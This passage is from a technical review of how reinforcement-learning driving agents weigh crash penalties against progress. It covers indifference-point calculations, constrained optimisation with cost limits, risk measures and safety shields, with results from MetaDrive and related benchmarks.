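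The way researchers chose the numbers probably contributed too. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A designer working this way will notice an agent that crashes constantly, but the method does not produce a penalty that reflects how bad a crash is.

### How many kilometres per crash?

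Passing the parked-versus-crash test is a low bar, because it involves a certain crash. To measure how much risk a reward function accepts, Knox and colleagues calculated its indifference point, the crash frequency at which driving and staying parked have the same value. If $q$ is the share of drives that succeed and the rest crash halfway, the indifference point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

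where $G$ is the return. At that point there are $q/(1-q)$ completed drives for every crash, and the crashed drive adds half a route. On a route of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

$$D = \left(\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

Suppose that on a 1 km route, a completed drive has a return of 10, a crash −20 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability $q$ of completing the drive satisfies $10q = 20(1-q)$. This gives $q = 2/3$, or two completed drives per crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, the car covers 2.5 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that has a higher expected return than staying parked.

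The two reward functions that passed the first test did no better than this. The junction reward accepts a crash every 110 metres, and the one for crowded streets accepts one every 1.02 km. (For the second, the paper's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed. The published 1.02 km follows from the full formula, which gives the −2,342 in the table.)

For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from driving over the legal alcohol limit. A policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions.

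The comparison is rough because simulators count every contact, while many minor bumps never reach the police, and because a 40-metre trip through a crowd is harder than an average stretch of road. But the two human crash rates given at the start also come from different counting methods and driving locations, and they differ only by a factor of about 30. Such differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

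Details that look unrelated to safety, such as the time limit and route length, also move the indifference point. In the crowded-streets task, every return is negative, and driving is worthwhile only because a parked car keeps losing points until time runs out at 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, the parked return would be −240, and the crash rate at the indifference point would rise to one per 420 metres. With the returns of 10 and −20 above, the same reward function gives a rate of one crash per 2.5 km on a 1 km route and one per 5 km on a 2 km route.

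The calculation is simpler if the reward is a fixed amount $a$ per metre. A crash penalty of $K$ then cancels out the reward from $K/a$ metres of driving, so the accepted distance per crash is

$$D = \frac{K}{a}$$

on a route of any length. This gives designers a quick check: divide the crash penalty by the reward per metre. For CARLA's 2017 reward, the answer is about 2 metres.

### The same test on recent rewards

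By this measure, reward functions from 2025 and 2026 still allow crash rates far above those of human drivers. Li and Okhrin give 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms are counted, the reward passes the parked-versus-crash test, but it allows a vehicle collision every 0.9 route lengths or a pedestrian collision every 1.1. Since each crashed drive covers half a route, crashes would outnumber arrivals in both cases. However, their safe agents also had to keep a separate measure of risk under a limit.

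In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues give a car a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and subtract $C(1+0.1v)$ for hitting another vehicle, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. They draw $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each car to create a variety of drivers. When $C$ is 1, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. A crash also ends the drive, but only for cars with $C$ of at least 0.5.

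*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar formula, with 1 point for reaching a goal and a collision penalty of up to $3+0.1v$. A crash at 10 metres per second then loses the car 4 points, so if the car gets no reward before reaching its goal, the accepted rate is one crash per 4.5 trips. The time penalty applies only to a car that is moving or accelerating, so a parked car loses nothing by waiting. This avoids the fault in the roundabout reward.

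*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a November paper from the electric-car maker Xiaomi, describes a learned simulator that generates camera images of traffic, and uses it to further train an existing driving policy. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress, staying on the road, time to collision, collisions and comfort. The progress term is the distance covered in a step divided by 5, capped at 1, and the collision term is −1.

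The Xiaomi team did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't run the test exactly, but they can work out what the weights would have to be. If distances are in metres and the car covers no more than 5 metres per step, the progress terms add up to 100 over 500 metres. Leaving the other terms aside, driving 500 metres and then crashing scores higher than staying parked unless the collision weight is more than 100 times the progress weight. For driving to score higher only when crashes are rarer than one per 800,000 km, the American figure for police-reported crashes, the collision weight would have to be 160 million times the progress weight, and it is almost certainly smaller than that.

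Even so, the further training made the policy safer. It collided in 4 of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 12 for the better of two existing systems, and made almost the same progress. These counts are small, but they suggest an improvement.

This result shows that the indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash, which is its main limit. In most traffic situations, the agent can avoid a crash while losing little progress, and even a small penalty is enough to make it do so. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means giving up substantial progress, as it does behind the slow lorry. A small crash penalty can therefore produce a policy with a low average crash rate that still takes serious risks in the few situations where they increase its reward.

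### What would a realistic penalty be?

One way to set the crash penalty is to start from an acceptable crash rate. If each completed 1 km route has a return of 10 and staying parked has a return of 0, a limit of one crash per 800,000 km requires a crash return of about −8 million. Matching the San Francisco figure of one crash per 24,800 km requires about −248,000.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money instead. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used 11.6 million dollars per life in 2020. Suppose overtaking the lorry saves a minute, and the passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour. The overtake saves 33 cents of time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of killing someone is below about 1 in 35 million. If a completed overtake earns a reward of 1, the penalty for a fatal crash should therefore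 be about 35 million. A penalty of 10 also puts a price on a life, and a much lower one, though some people will object to setting any price at all.

The usual objection to such penalties is that they stop the agent from learning. If an untrained agent crashes in one drive out of ten, with 1 point for a success and a penalty of 35 million for a crash, its average return is about −3.5 million, compared with 0 for staying parked. The agent will learn to stay parked, which is the correct decision given how badly it drives, but it can't improve without moving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained on rewards made up entirely of penalties also barely move.

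Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that designers should respond by changing the training rather than the goal. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, as Xiaomi did. They can also start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. The small penalty is temporary shaping, and once it reaches its full value, the agent is learning the task the designer intended.

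In the overtaking example, driving stays worthwhile as long as the crash penalty is below $(1-p)/p$, where $p is the probability of a crash. The penalty could therefore rise as the agent improves, with a limit of 9 when it crashes in one drive out of ten and 999 when it crashes in one out of a thousand. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) does adjust its reward during training, multiplying the collision and progress weights by factors that depend on how far training has advanced.

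I think this is a good answer to the objection that the agent will get stuck. I'm less sure that it can raise the penalty all the way to 35 million. The designer has to know the current crash rate to tell when the next increase is safe, and that rate gets harder to measure as crashes become rarer.

### When accidents are one in a million

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that this difficulty is fundamental. They also used overtaking as their example, and they proposed RSS a year later.

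Suppose every drive without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether and how smoothly the car overtakes. An accident has a return of $-r$ and happens with probability $p$, so accidents lower the average return by $pr$. If $pr$ is much smaller than 1, the agent can gain more by completing a few extra overtakes than it loses through accidents, and it may learn to drive recklessly. To keep accidents as rare as $p$, the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$.

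But a large $r$ makes returns extremely variable. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

If the probability of an accident is one in a million and the penalty is ten million, accidents lower the average return by 10, which is enough to matter. The variance of the return is about $10^{-6} \times 10^{14} = 10^8$, so the standard deviation is 10,000. All other differences in the agent's behavior change the return by at most 2.

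Suppose we test a policy on a million overtakes. There is a 37% chance that it has no accidents and looks perfectly safe. Each accident lowers the measured average by 10. We would need to test this policy and one twice as dangerous on about 12 million overtakes each to separate their averages by two standard errors.

The agent has to make comparisons like this throughout training. If each update to the policy uses 100,000 overtakes, about nine updates in ten contain no accident, and these favour whatever gets the car past the lorry most often. A single accident lowers an update's average return by 100, which hides anything the agent could have learned from that update about smooth driving. The update also makes every action in the drive that crashed less likely, including the harmless ones.

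A standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, usually the predicted return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate, since it depends on the same rare accidents. Even a perfect prediction would leave most of the noise, because nobody knows in advance which one drive in a million will end in an accident.

The argument combines two problems. The first is that accidents are rare. After $n$ drives, the relative error in the estimated average penalty from accidents is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$, which does not depend on the size of the penalty, so lowering $r$ would not make accidents easier to measure. The second is that a large penalty magnifies the absolute error until it hides the rewards for everything else. Learning about safety and progress separately can avoid the second problem but not the first.

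The three researchers concluded that safety should not depend on the reward, so they enforced it with fixed constraints outside the learned part of the system. They showed the resulting design handling a difficult merge, but called this a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They argued against a very large penalty on mathematical grounds and did not test how well an agent learns with one.

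### More simulation, earlier warnings and better sampling

Simulation has become far faster since 2016. At the 300,000 steps per second reported for PufferDrive, one graphics processor can simulate 5,000 six-second overtakes every second, so the 12 million overtakes in the example take 40 minutes. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulators that run hundreds to thousands of traffic scenes at once and update the policy whenever they have collected enough experience.

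This considerably weakens the argument for risks of one in a million. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an accident probability of one in a billion, and at that level the same comparison would take four weeks for each policy. A training run needs thousands of updates, so it could not come close to that precision at each one.

They also describe $1/p$ drives as the minimum any learner needs, because it takes that many on average to see one accident. This is too pessimistic for an agent that starts out driving badly, because it crashes thousands of times early in training, and what it learns from those crashes can help it avoid rarer ones later. How much it helps depends on whether the rare crashes resemble the common ones. An agent that has often hit oncoming cars should recognise a late overtake as dangerous, but it may have learned nothing about a lorry that sheds its load.

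Earlier and more frequent warnings make the feedback less noisy. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term based on RSS to the collision penalty, so the agent loses reward for getting dangerously close to other vehicles even if it never touches them. A year earlier, Abouelazm and colleagues had found no leading reinforcement learning method for driving that used RSS in this way. Xiaomi's reward has a similar term, which starts when the time to collision falls below 3 seconds and reaches full size at 1.5 seconds.

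If such a warning occurs in one overtake out of a hundred, the agent gets 10,000 times as much feedback as from accidents that occur in one out of a million. But the agent then learns to avoid warnings rather than accidents themselves. Warning terms are a form of reward shaping, usually without the guarantee described above, and they have the same faults as the danger measure they are based on. For example, Xiaomi's warning term would not penalise tailgating at a matched speed.

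Better sampling deals with the rarity of accidents more directly. Suppose the designer makes accidents 1,000 times as common in training by choosing more dangerous scenes, and gives each a thousandth of the weight to compensate. The accident probability rises to one in a thousand, the effective penalty falls to 10,000, and accidents still lower the average return by 10. But the variance drops from $10^8$ to $10^5$, so the same precision takes a thousandth as many drives. This works only if the designer knows which scenes are dangerous and how common they are on real roads.

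*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the first half of this idea by altering training scenes to threaten the current policy. Without the second half, which corrects for how common each scene really is, the effect depends on what the agent can see. If an oncoming car is visibly too close, extra practice teaches the agent to handle it. If the danger is hidden, such as an oncoming driver who will not brake, the agent learns to expect such drivers far more often than they occur, and it drives as though the crash penalty were higher than the designer chose.

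## A limit on expected harm

A designer who cannot say how many points a crash should cost may still be able to say how many crashes are acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes that number as its cost limit, $d$. In symbols, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

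Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and both averages are over all the drives the policy $\pi$ might produce. Some algorithms instead limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a drive.

### Letting training find the penalty

Most algorithms for this problem use a Lagrangian method, which combines return and cost in one number:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

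$J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for each unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Drive with the current policy and estimate its expected cost, $\hat{J}_C$.
2. Change the policy to increase the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Update the multiplier, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left[0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right]$$

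The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. In *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for comparing such algorithms on driving tasks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recommend changing the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, which needs time to respond to each new penalty. When they increased the multiplier's step size, the results fluctuated and sometimes got much worse.

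### Overtaking on half of all occasions

Suppose a safe overtake earns a reward of 1, and waiting behind the lorry or crashing earns 0. A crash counts as 1 unit of harm, 2% of overtakes end in a crash, and expected harm is limited to 0.01 per occasion. If the car overtakes on a share $x$ of occasions, its expected return is $0.98x$ and its expected harm is $0.02x$. Both grow with $x$, and the expected harm reaches the limit at $x = 0.5$. The best policy within the limit therefore overtakes half the time, for instance by tossing a coin.

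With a multiplier of $\lambda$, an overtake is worth $0.98 - 0.02\lambda$, which is zero when $\lambda$ is 49. Below 49 the car always overtakes, so the cost is 2% and the multiplier rises. Above 49 it always waits, so the cost is zero and the multiplier falls. The multiplier can settle only at 49, but in practice it tends to oscillate around it. A common remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, which also reacts to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast it is rising.

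The limit is equivalent to a crash penalty. With a penalty of 49, the formula from the previous section makes overtaking worthwhile when the risk is below 2%, which is exactly the risk in this example. A designer who chooses a limit of 1% has therefore valued a crash at 49 overtakes, probably without knowing it. Raising the limit to 1.1% would let the car overtake on 55% of occasions and add 0.049 to the average return, or 49 for each extra crash.

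Stating the limit instead of the penalty still has advantages. Regulators and passengers can understand a crash rate, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If a safe overtake earned 2 instead of 1, the multiplier would settle at 98 and the car would still overtake half the time. A designer using a fixed penalty would have to raise it from 49 to 98 to get the same behavior.

A fixed penalty on every crash also can't make the car choose the half-and-half policy. Any penalty above 49 makes the car always wait, any penalty below 49 makes it always overtake, and at 49 waiting and overtaking score the same. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. They cite a theorem that penalising the excess gives the same solution as imposing the limit if the penalty factor is large enough. In the example, any factor above 49 works. This removes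 the need for a moving multiplier, but the designer has to guess a large enough factor.

The drawback of a limit is that it does not reward the agent for being safer than required. If overtaking led to a crash only 0.5% of the time, the agent could always overtake without reaching the limit. The multiplier would fall to zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a safer way of overtaking to a slightly faster one.

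### Early results on MetaDrive

In an early study from 2021, Li and colleagues compared penalties with limits on MetaDrive roads with obstacles. They trained two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, with either a fixed penalty for cost (which they call reward shaping) or a limit with a multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which makes small changes to the policy and tries to keep the policy within the limit after each change. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with five random seeds, and the cost limit was 1 per drive.

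| Method | Cost per test drive | Drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC, limit | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO, limit | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |

The multiplier cut the cost by almost half for both algorithms. It lowered SAC's success rate but more than doubled PPO's, so a limit does not always reduce progress. CPO had the lowest cost mainly because it made so little progress. It had about eight violating steps for every completed drive, while SAC with a limit had fewer than three.

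None of the three constrained methods met the limit of 1. One likely reason is that the limit applied to the training roads, while the table shows results on new roads. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that policies trained on few roads had high costs on new roads even when their training costs were low.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) reported a more impressive result in *SafeDreamer*. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings that also predicts costs. In the version they tested on MetaDrive, the agent uses this model to imagine short drives and improves its policy on them, with a multiplier on the predicted cost. It reached the destination every time at an average cost of 2.2, while PPO with a fixed penalty arrived in 72% of drives at a cost of 14.1. The trained car stopped when traffic ahead was dense and moved on when it thinned out.

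However, this test consisted of ten drives on the training road, with other vehicles placed at random. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. The result shows that the agent learned this road well, but Li and colleagues required more of their agent.

For tasks with camera images, Huang and colleagues generally set the limit at 2, because the learned model predicts a small cost even in safe situations and no plan would meet a limit of zero. The usual limit in the robot-navigation benchmark they used for most of their experiments is 25.

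### Spending the rest of the allowance

A limit on average risk allows high risks on single trips. Suppose overtaking has a crash risk of 0.5% on half of all occasions and 5% on the other half, and the limit is still 1%. Overtaking on every low-risk occasion adds only 0.25 percentage points to the crash rate. The best policy therefore also overtakes on 30% of the high-risk occasions, which adds the remaining 0.75 points.

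A fixed penalty of 49 would rule out all the hard overtakes, because it permits only risks below 2%. Under the limit, the multiplier drops to 19 and the accepted risk rises to 5%. The limit allows more dangerous driving when there is more easy driving.

One argument for average limits is that they directly control the total number of crashes, which is what matters to public health. This is a fair argument for a fleet operator or a regulator, but it is less convincing to an oncoming driver who meets the car during one of the 5% overtakes and gets no benefit from its caution elsewhere.

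One answer is to apply the limit to every situation separately. If $J_C(\pi \mid s)$ is the expected future cost when the car starts from situation $s$, the requirement becomes

$$J_C(\pi \mid s) \le d \quad \text{for every feasible } s$$

where a feasible situation is one in which some policy could still meet the limit. The car can then no longer offset a dangerous overtake with caution on other roads. It could still toss a coin, though. Overtaking on one hard occasion in five gives an expected cost of 1%, which just meets the limit. To prevent this, the policy must always take the same action in the same situation. It would then have to wait whenever the risk of overtaking was above 1%.

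Feasible Actor-Critic, a 2021 method, does this with a second neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each situation. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary multiplier and with their own fixed penalty on any excess, using MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic. They trained each agent for a million steps, with five seeds. The ordinary multiplier gave a success rate of 74% and a cost of 9.2 per drive. Feasible Actor-Critic lowered the cost to 3.3 and the success rate to 68%. The fixed penalty, also applied to each situation, gave a success rate of 73% and a cost of 4.3.

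Setting a limit for every situation therefore removed more than half of the violations with little loss of progress. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95% margin on the 9.2 figure is almost 5 in each direction. The multiplier network was also unstable, which is the main argument for the simpler fixed penalty.

These costs are still far above the limit, which was 0.1 for the discounted future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, that corresponds to about one violating step in every 1,000 if violations are evenly spread. No drive lasted longer than 1,000 steps, so the limit allows at most about one violating step per drive, and the best method had more than three. The algorithm enforces the limit only on its own estimates of future cost, so errors in those estimates could explain much of the gap.

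*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the limit on average harm and adds a second constraint on the near future. Fixed rules label each situation safe or unsafe based on speed, time to collision and heading. A network learns to predict whether the next five steps will all be safe, and a second multiplier penalises the policy when they will not.

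On 20 new MetaDrive maps, their agent completed 91% of drives at a cost of 1.3, while PPO with only the average limit completed 63% at a cost of 2.6. This suggests that an earlier and more specific warning can improve both safety and progress. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' methods is less useful because those figures are nearly identical to the published *SafeRL-Kit* results, which came from agents trained for a tenth as many steps.

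Five steps cover about half a second. When the car pulls out to pass the lorry with too little clear road, the crash is four seconds away, so the new constraint helps only if the time-to-collision rule already counts the situation as unsafe. The method therefore depends on the designer's time-to-collision threshold as well as on the limit on expected harm.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

Another answer to gambling is to limit the average over the worst drives instead of over all of them. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Li, Yu and colleagues define it for returns as

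$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\beta} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $Z$ is the return, $\beta$ is the share of worst outcomes to include, and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return that a share $\tau$ of drives falls below. For costs, the average covers the highest values instead.

Suppose one policy has one violating step in every drive, and another has 100 in one drive out of every 100 and none in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1, so a limit on the overall average cannot distinguish them. Over the worst 5% of drives, however, the first averages 1 and the second averages 20, so only the first would meet a limit of 2 on that average.

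In the overtaking example, CVaR changes much less. Every crash has a cost of 1, so if the crash rate $p$ is below 5%, the worst 5% of occasions have an average cost of $p/0.05$. Keeping that average below 1% requires a crash rate below 0.05%, which is equivalent to an ordinary limit 20 times as strict. The best policy would still gamble one time in 40. CVaR therefore helps when some violations are much worse than others, as they are on real roads, but not when the cost function gives every crash the same value.

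Li, Yu and colleagues apply CVaR to the return and set no cost limit, so the designer again has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. They supplement CVaR with a component that corrects unsafe actions.

### Balancing two directions of improvement

Some recent work changes how the policy learns from reward and cost. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a training step that changes the network's parameters in the best direction for reward may make safety worse.

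For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the best direction to change them is (4, 0) for reward and (−1, 1) for safety. We can test a small change against either goal by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of that goal's direction and adding the products. The change helps if the total is positive. Adding the two directions gives (3, 1), which scores 12 for reward but −2 for safety, so it makes the car less safe. The change (1, 2) scores 4 for reward and 1 for safety, so it improves both.

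At each step, the algorithm computes the change that most helps whichever goal gains least, while staying fairly close to the weighted sum. The trained policy had no collisions in 50 new simulated scenarios of multi-lane traffic, covering 600 km in total. During training, the algorithm produced fewer crashes and more arrivals than the same algorithm without the balancing step. The researchers did not compare the algorithm with a Lagrangian method.

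Six hundred kilometres without a collision is a much better record than the MetaDrive results above, although the roads had no scattered obstacles and the researchers left aggressive drivers for later work. The distance is still too short to rule out a crash rate as high as one per 200 km. The method also does not enforce the paper's stated limit of zero, because the weight on safety stays fixed at 1 and no step of the published algorithm compares the cost with the limit. The policy could not meet that limit anyway, because the cost function gives a small positive value even in ordinary driving.

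### Choosing the limit after training

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy whose limit designers can change without retraining. The policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded drives. It takes two targets as input, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed, and predicts what a recorded driver with those totals would have done next. After each step, the software subtracts the actual reward and cost from the targets. Designers can make the car more cautious by starting it with a smaller cost target.

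On its own, this only imitates drives with the requested totals, so Bai and colleagues give more weight to recorded drives that combine high return with low cost. They also add the usual multiplier, which rises and falls during training.

A user still can't get every combination of totals by asking for it. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the results of the imitation method can fall short of the requested totals. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\alpha + 2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of recorded drives that achieved those totals. If that share falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the bound becomes more than 80 times as large. A request for fast driving with no violations is therefore least reliable when the recordings contain few such drives.

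The tests of the method cover the nine fixed-dataset MetaDrive tasks, at the usual cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. The results below are averages, with returns scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded drive and 1 matches the best. A method counts as safe if its cost is below the limit.

| Method | Return | Cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RCDT, the new method | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| COptiDICE | 0.58 | 2.77 |
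| TraC | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CDT, imitation with targets only | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.08 |

TraC learns to copy desirable drives and avoid undesirable ones, while FISOR searches for the largest set of situations from which the car can avoid all violations. COptiDICE is designed to limit the average cost, but it exceeds the limit by a wide margin here.

The ranking depends heavily on the limit. Among the safe methods, RCDT has the highest return. If the limits were 30% lower and the policies drove the same way, RCDT would narrowly fail and TraC would rank first. If the limits were half as high, TraC would fail too and FISOR would rank first, with about half of RCDT's return. In practice the results would differ, because RCDT can take a smaller allowance as input and designers can retrain the others. But the benchmark doesn't reward staying far below the limit, so it favours methods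 that use most of their allowance.

### What the limits would mean on a road

Even the stricter MetaDrive limits are loose by the standards of real traffic. The cost counts time steps, so an average of 2 could mean two separate collisions per drive or one contact lasting a fifth of a second. Some of the collisions are with traffic cones, which complicates comparisons with human crash rates.

The drives are also short. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, SAC with a limit had an average return of 324, most of it earned at one point per metre, so a typical drive was roughly 300 metres long. At a cost of 1.9 per drive, the car either collided about every 160 metres or had fewer, longer collisions. Even if only one drive in ten involved a collision, the car would collide about every 3 km.

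Matching the San Francisco figure of one crash per 24,800 km would require a limit of about one crash per 83,000 such drives. The multiplier would not adjust well to a limit this low. If each update used 100 drives, nearly every update would contain no crash, so the multiplier would drift downwards whether or not the policy met the limit. A single crash would make the estimated cost more than 800 times the limit and push the multiplier up sharply. The multiplier would then need over 800 updates without a crash to come back down.

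## Blocking or overriding unsafe actions

Unlike a cost limit, which relies on counting crashes, a shield checks each action the policy proposes before the car carries it out, and substitutes another if the check fails. In principle, the designer can then train the policy on progress alone and leave crash risk to the shield.

### Learned desires and fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed an early version in the 2016 paper that argued against relying on a large crash penalty. They divided driving into a learned part and a fixed part. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or stay clear of it. The fixed part is an optimisation program that looks for the path that best fits these desires. Giving way, for example, means arriving at the crossing point of the two paths at least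 half a second after the other car. The program rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same moment, however well the path fits the desires.

In the demonstration, each planned path covered one second. That is too short to detect the failed overtake in time, because the crash becomes unavoidable two seconds before contact. The constraints also used a single predicted path for each other car, so they gave no protection if a driver did something else.

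### A shield, step by step

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, addressed both problems for lane changes on motorways. Their policy chooses between changing left, changing right and carrying on. Before each choice, the shield runs through these steps:

1. Calculate every position that each of the other vehicles could reach over the next few seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway.
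2. Turn each available manoeuvre into a path of up to 2.7 seconds.
3. Add full braking to the end of each path.
4. Remove any manoeuvre whose path, including the braking, overlaps a position that another vehicle could occupy at that time.
5. Let the policy choose from the rest. If nothing is left, hand over to a cruise controller that has its own proof of safety.

The braking in step 3 only checks that the car could still stop safely, and the car never carries it out. If a car starts with a safe fallback and accepts only plans that end with another one, it always has a safe fallback. This is consistent with the argument that no action is absolutely safe, because step 1 leaves out moves that break the rules in the model.

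The researchers took recorded German motorway traffic, removed one vehicle from each 12-second scene, and had each agent try to reach the place where that vehicle had ended up. The shielded agents caused no collisions in training or testing, while the unshielded ones caused collisions in about 1% of test scenes. But the shielded agents reached the goal in only 75–88% of scenes, compared with 95–97% for the unshielded ones.

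Agents trained without the shield and given it only for the test also caused no collisions, and they reached the goal in 87% of scenes. Training that happens entirely in a simulator therefore has little need for a shield. The shield cut the number of training steps by two-thirds, but each step took almost 50 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

### Junctions and direct control

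Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the method to town traffic. An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds from which the car can always stop behind whatever is in front of it. For an obstacle at position $s_j$ along the lane, the conditions are

$$s \le s_j - \Delta_{\text{safe}}(v), \qquad v \le v_{\max}$$

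where $s$ is the car's position, $v$ its speed, $v_{\max}$ the speed limit and $\Delta_{\text{safe}}(v)$ the gap it needs at that speed.

At a junction, other cars can also come from the side. The shield finds the stretch of the car's lane that they could enter, calculates the earliest time one could get there, and treats the stretch as occupied from then on. The car may go only if it can clear the stretch before then or still stop short of it. It can fall back on either full braking or full acceleration out of the junction followed by braking.

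At three junctions in Aachen, only the agents shielded by both a junction check and a check on gaps within a lane caused no collisions, but they reached the goal in just 25–30% of test scenes. Unshielded agents reached it in 44–75% of scenes and collided in 1.4–7.2%. The junction check caused most of the lost progress. With only the gap check, agents reached the goal in 55–76% of scenes but still collided in 2–5%.

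Both of these shields work with a fixed list of manoeuvres. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, corrects the steering and acceleration directly. If $h$ is the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the safe gap, the action must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

With $\gamma$ at 3 per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may lose that margin at up to 30 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre to spare at up to 3 metres per second. A car with no margin may not get any closer. If the proposed action violates this condition or a similar one for the lane or the car behind, the shield replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies all of them.

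No shielded agent caused a collision in any of the tests below, so the table gives collisions only for the unshielded ones.

| Test traffic | Collisions without a shield | Goal reached without a shield | Goal reached with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, list of manoeuvres | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% | 75–88% |
| Town junctions, list of manoeuvres | 1.4–7.2% | 44–75% | 25–30% |
| Motorway, direct control, log replay | 3.1% | 83% | 93% |
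| Motorway, direct control, reactive traffic | 0.9% | 88% | 69% |

The third row shows that a shield can also improve progress. Wang suggests this is because the agent had less to learn and could concentrate on reaching the goal. The fourth row gives results for the same trained agents in a different simulator, where the benefit did not carry over.

Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* describes a shield that corrects a whole two-second plan. Every 0.4 seconds, the shield predicts where other vehicles could be and works out which positions and speeds the car could reach without touching them. It keeps only the routes that end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can go on avoiding collisions indefinitely. It then selects the path closest to the policy's proposal. The agent never caused a collision or left the road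 during training, and it learned faster than an unshielded one.

The analysis is "online" because it happens during the drive and covers only the current situation. Krasowski points out that checking a policy in advance would mean covering every possible traffic situation and repeating the work after each update. The online check has to be fast, but Wang and Althoff's took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the interval between plans. They expect rewriting the prototype to speed it up.

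### When the constraints can bend

Model predictive control also plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Fast versions search only near the previous plan, so if that plan keeps the car behind a lorry, the search may never include passing it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned policy to propose a complete path, and the controller searches around that path. The paper dates from a 2023 conference but was posted in December 2025.

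Combining the policy with the controller made the car safer than using either alone, but still far from safe. In 1,000 simulated motorway drives in light traffic, 21.5% of drives with the combination ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 30.8% for the policy alone and 62.5% for the controller alone. In dense traffic the figures were 35.3%, 54.0% and 78.8%. The combination also kept close to its target speed.

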